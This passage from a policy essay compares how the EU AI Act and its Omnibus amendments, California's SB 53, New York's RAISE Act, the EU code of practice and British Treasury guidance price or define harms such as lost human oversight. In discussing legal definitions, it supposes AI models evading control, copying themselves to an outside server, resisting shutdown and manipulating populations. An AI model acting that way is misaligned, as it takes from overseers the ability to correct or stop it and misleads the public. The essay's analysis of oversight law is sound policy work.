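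EU leaders had also decided to simplify the rules before anyone calculated these savings. They asked for simpler regulation at their summits in March, June and October 2025, mostly because they feared that Europe was falling behind economically. Savings of a few hundred million euros are small compared with the EU's economy, and the estimate probably changed few votes.

The AI Act shows that lawmakers sometimes adopt a rule when only its costs have been priced. In 2021 the Commission estimated the cost of human oversight but put no price on its benefits, and lawmakers still made oversight a duty. The Omnibus added new bans that apply from 2 December 2026. Companies may not sell AI systems that are meant to produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse, and must take reasonable precautions if their systems could foreseeably be used that way. Parliament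 and the Council justified the bans by the victims' dignity, autonomy and privacy and by the lasting psychological harm, and gave no figure for any of them. Such images have identifiable victims, and the bans hurt few legitimate businesses. The case for requiring oversight is harder to make because the requirement affects more legitimate businesses and the victims of weak oversight are harder to identify. A person whom a system wrongly rejects may never learn that nobody checked the decision.

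Even so, the lack of a number probably made the delay easier. Companies' costs were estimated as a range, to the nearest hundred thousand euros, while the loss to everyone else was covered only by a statement that nothing would change. *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus*, from the Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin research centre, calls the package's savings estimates overly simplistic and one-sided, and argues that other effects could outweigh the savings. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, rejects the claim that the changes were merely technical and did not need an impact assessment. The word "technical" also hides the difference between proposals that simplify administration and those that alter safeguards, which Skiotytė's *A Digital Omnibus*, a study for the European Parliament, separates.

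These critics mostly wanted somebody to describe what people would lose, as the Commission had done for each option in 2021, rather than put a price on it. When the EPA stopped pricing cleaner air, it still described the benefit in words alongside the cost in dollars. In 2025 the Commission reported its savings without even describing the losses.

The Omnibus also weakened a duty that oversight depends on. The original Act required companies to ensure that staff who work with AI systems understand them well enough. The new text requires only that companies take measures to support this. Lawmakers cited evidence that the old wording was a burden, especially for small firms, and thought companies should make these skills a priority whether or not the law required it. Staff who oversee high-risk systems must still be trained once the rules for those systems take effect.

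### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1bn of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded its developer's or user's control, or acted without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

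New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1bn of damage. Later amendments brought it closer to the Californian law. Treating $1bn as equal to 100 deaths implies $10m per death, about the value American policymakers put on a life, while the Californian figures imply $20m. The legislators may not have intended either value, and both laws count a serious injury the same as a death. The thresholds still allow a rough comparison of money with lives, but neither law gives an equivalent for lost control.

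A loss of human oversight, government responsiveness or personal agency would almost never meet these thresholds. Officials can lose the ability to reverse an AI system's decisions without anyone dying or any property being damaged. Ministers can stop listening to voters without a model doing anything like committing a crime, and people who let an assistant run their lives are using the product as its maker intended.

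SB 53 covers a model that evades control, but only if this creates a material risk of deaths or damage on the required scale, so a model that copied itself to an outside server and stayed there might or might not qualify. Evasion also implies that the developer or user wanted to keep control, so the definition doesn't cover cases where people hand over decisions willingly or because their competitors have done so, however much they hand over.

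The "single incident" requirement excludes most gradual harm, even when it costs money. If AI pricing systems overcharged 20 million people by $100 a year each, the combined loss would be $2bn a year, twice the threshold, but no single event would cause it. Economists disagree even about when some banking crises began, and if a country gradually became unable to run its courts without AI, nobody could identify a single incident in which that happened.

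Legislators had good reasons to draw the line this way. They wanted rules that a few large developers could follow and a court could apply, and counting deaths is much easier than measuring influence. A duty to report every model that reduced human agency would either be impossible to enforce or cover nearly every model. A legislature that wanted to include loss of control would need a countable trigger, such as the number of decisions that trained officials could still reverse.

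### Risks on a list

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, has no threshold of deaths or damage. Companies can choose to follow it to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for their most capable models, and the Omnibus did not postpone those duties. Developers who follow its safety chapter must assess four risks in every case. Weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks are close to the Californian list, and the other two are loss of control and harmful manipulation.

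The code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It defines harmful manipulation as using AI to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make important decisions, which the drafters noted could undermine democratic processes. Neither definition requires anyone to die or lose money. A developer whose model resisted being shut down would have to deal with that risk even if it had caused no damage.

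The code can list these risks without pricing them because it lets each developer decide how much risk to accept. Each company sets its own risk levels, explains how it chose them, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable before it releases a model. The Commission can challenge that decision. A company that set a generous limit for manipulation would in effect be deciding how much manipulation of the public to risk, and it would also earn the revenue from the release.

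The code's definitions still leave out much of what Kulveit and colleagues describe, because they cover models that take control or deceive people on a large scale more than people who gradually stop deciding for themselves. A government that could shut down every AI system it uses would count as in control under them, even if it never did so because hospitals and tax offices could not work without those systems. An assistant that writes a user's messages at her request is not manipulating a population, although thousands of such users could end up acting on views that are not theirs.

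### Has any government valued the loss?

No government appears to have published a value for lost agency or lost oversight. The closest thing to a method is the wellbeing guidance that the British Treasury published alongside the Green Book in 2021, which lets analysts put a price on changes in people's life satisfaction. A one-point change on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year, is worth about £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000.

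Analysts could use this for any harm that makes people less satisfied, including the distress of unemployment that lost income does not explain. If losing influence to AI systems lowered the satisfaction of 50 million adults by a tenth of a point, the loss would be £1,300 each, or £65bn a year, which would be enough to justify a lot of oversight.

But someone would have to show that satisfaction falls, and neither the Swiss studies of voting rights nor users' ratings of Claude give much reason to expect that. A survey of people who had grown used to AI systems might find that their satisfaction had stayed the same or risen. Under the guidance, their loss of influence would then have a value of zero or count as a gain.

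The AI Act may eventually produce some evidence that is not about satisfaction. Public bodies will have to send regulators their Article 27 assessments, which describe who oversees each system. Researchers could compare these with how often staff overrule the systems and how many complaints succeed. The Commission plans to evaluate the Act in 2029. By then the duties for hiring, credit and policing will have applied for between one and two years, and those for AI in products for less time. The Act does not require anyone to record how well people did the same work before the system arrived, and an organisation that waits until 2029 to measure this may no longer have anyone who can do the work without the system.
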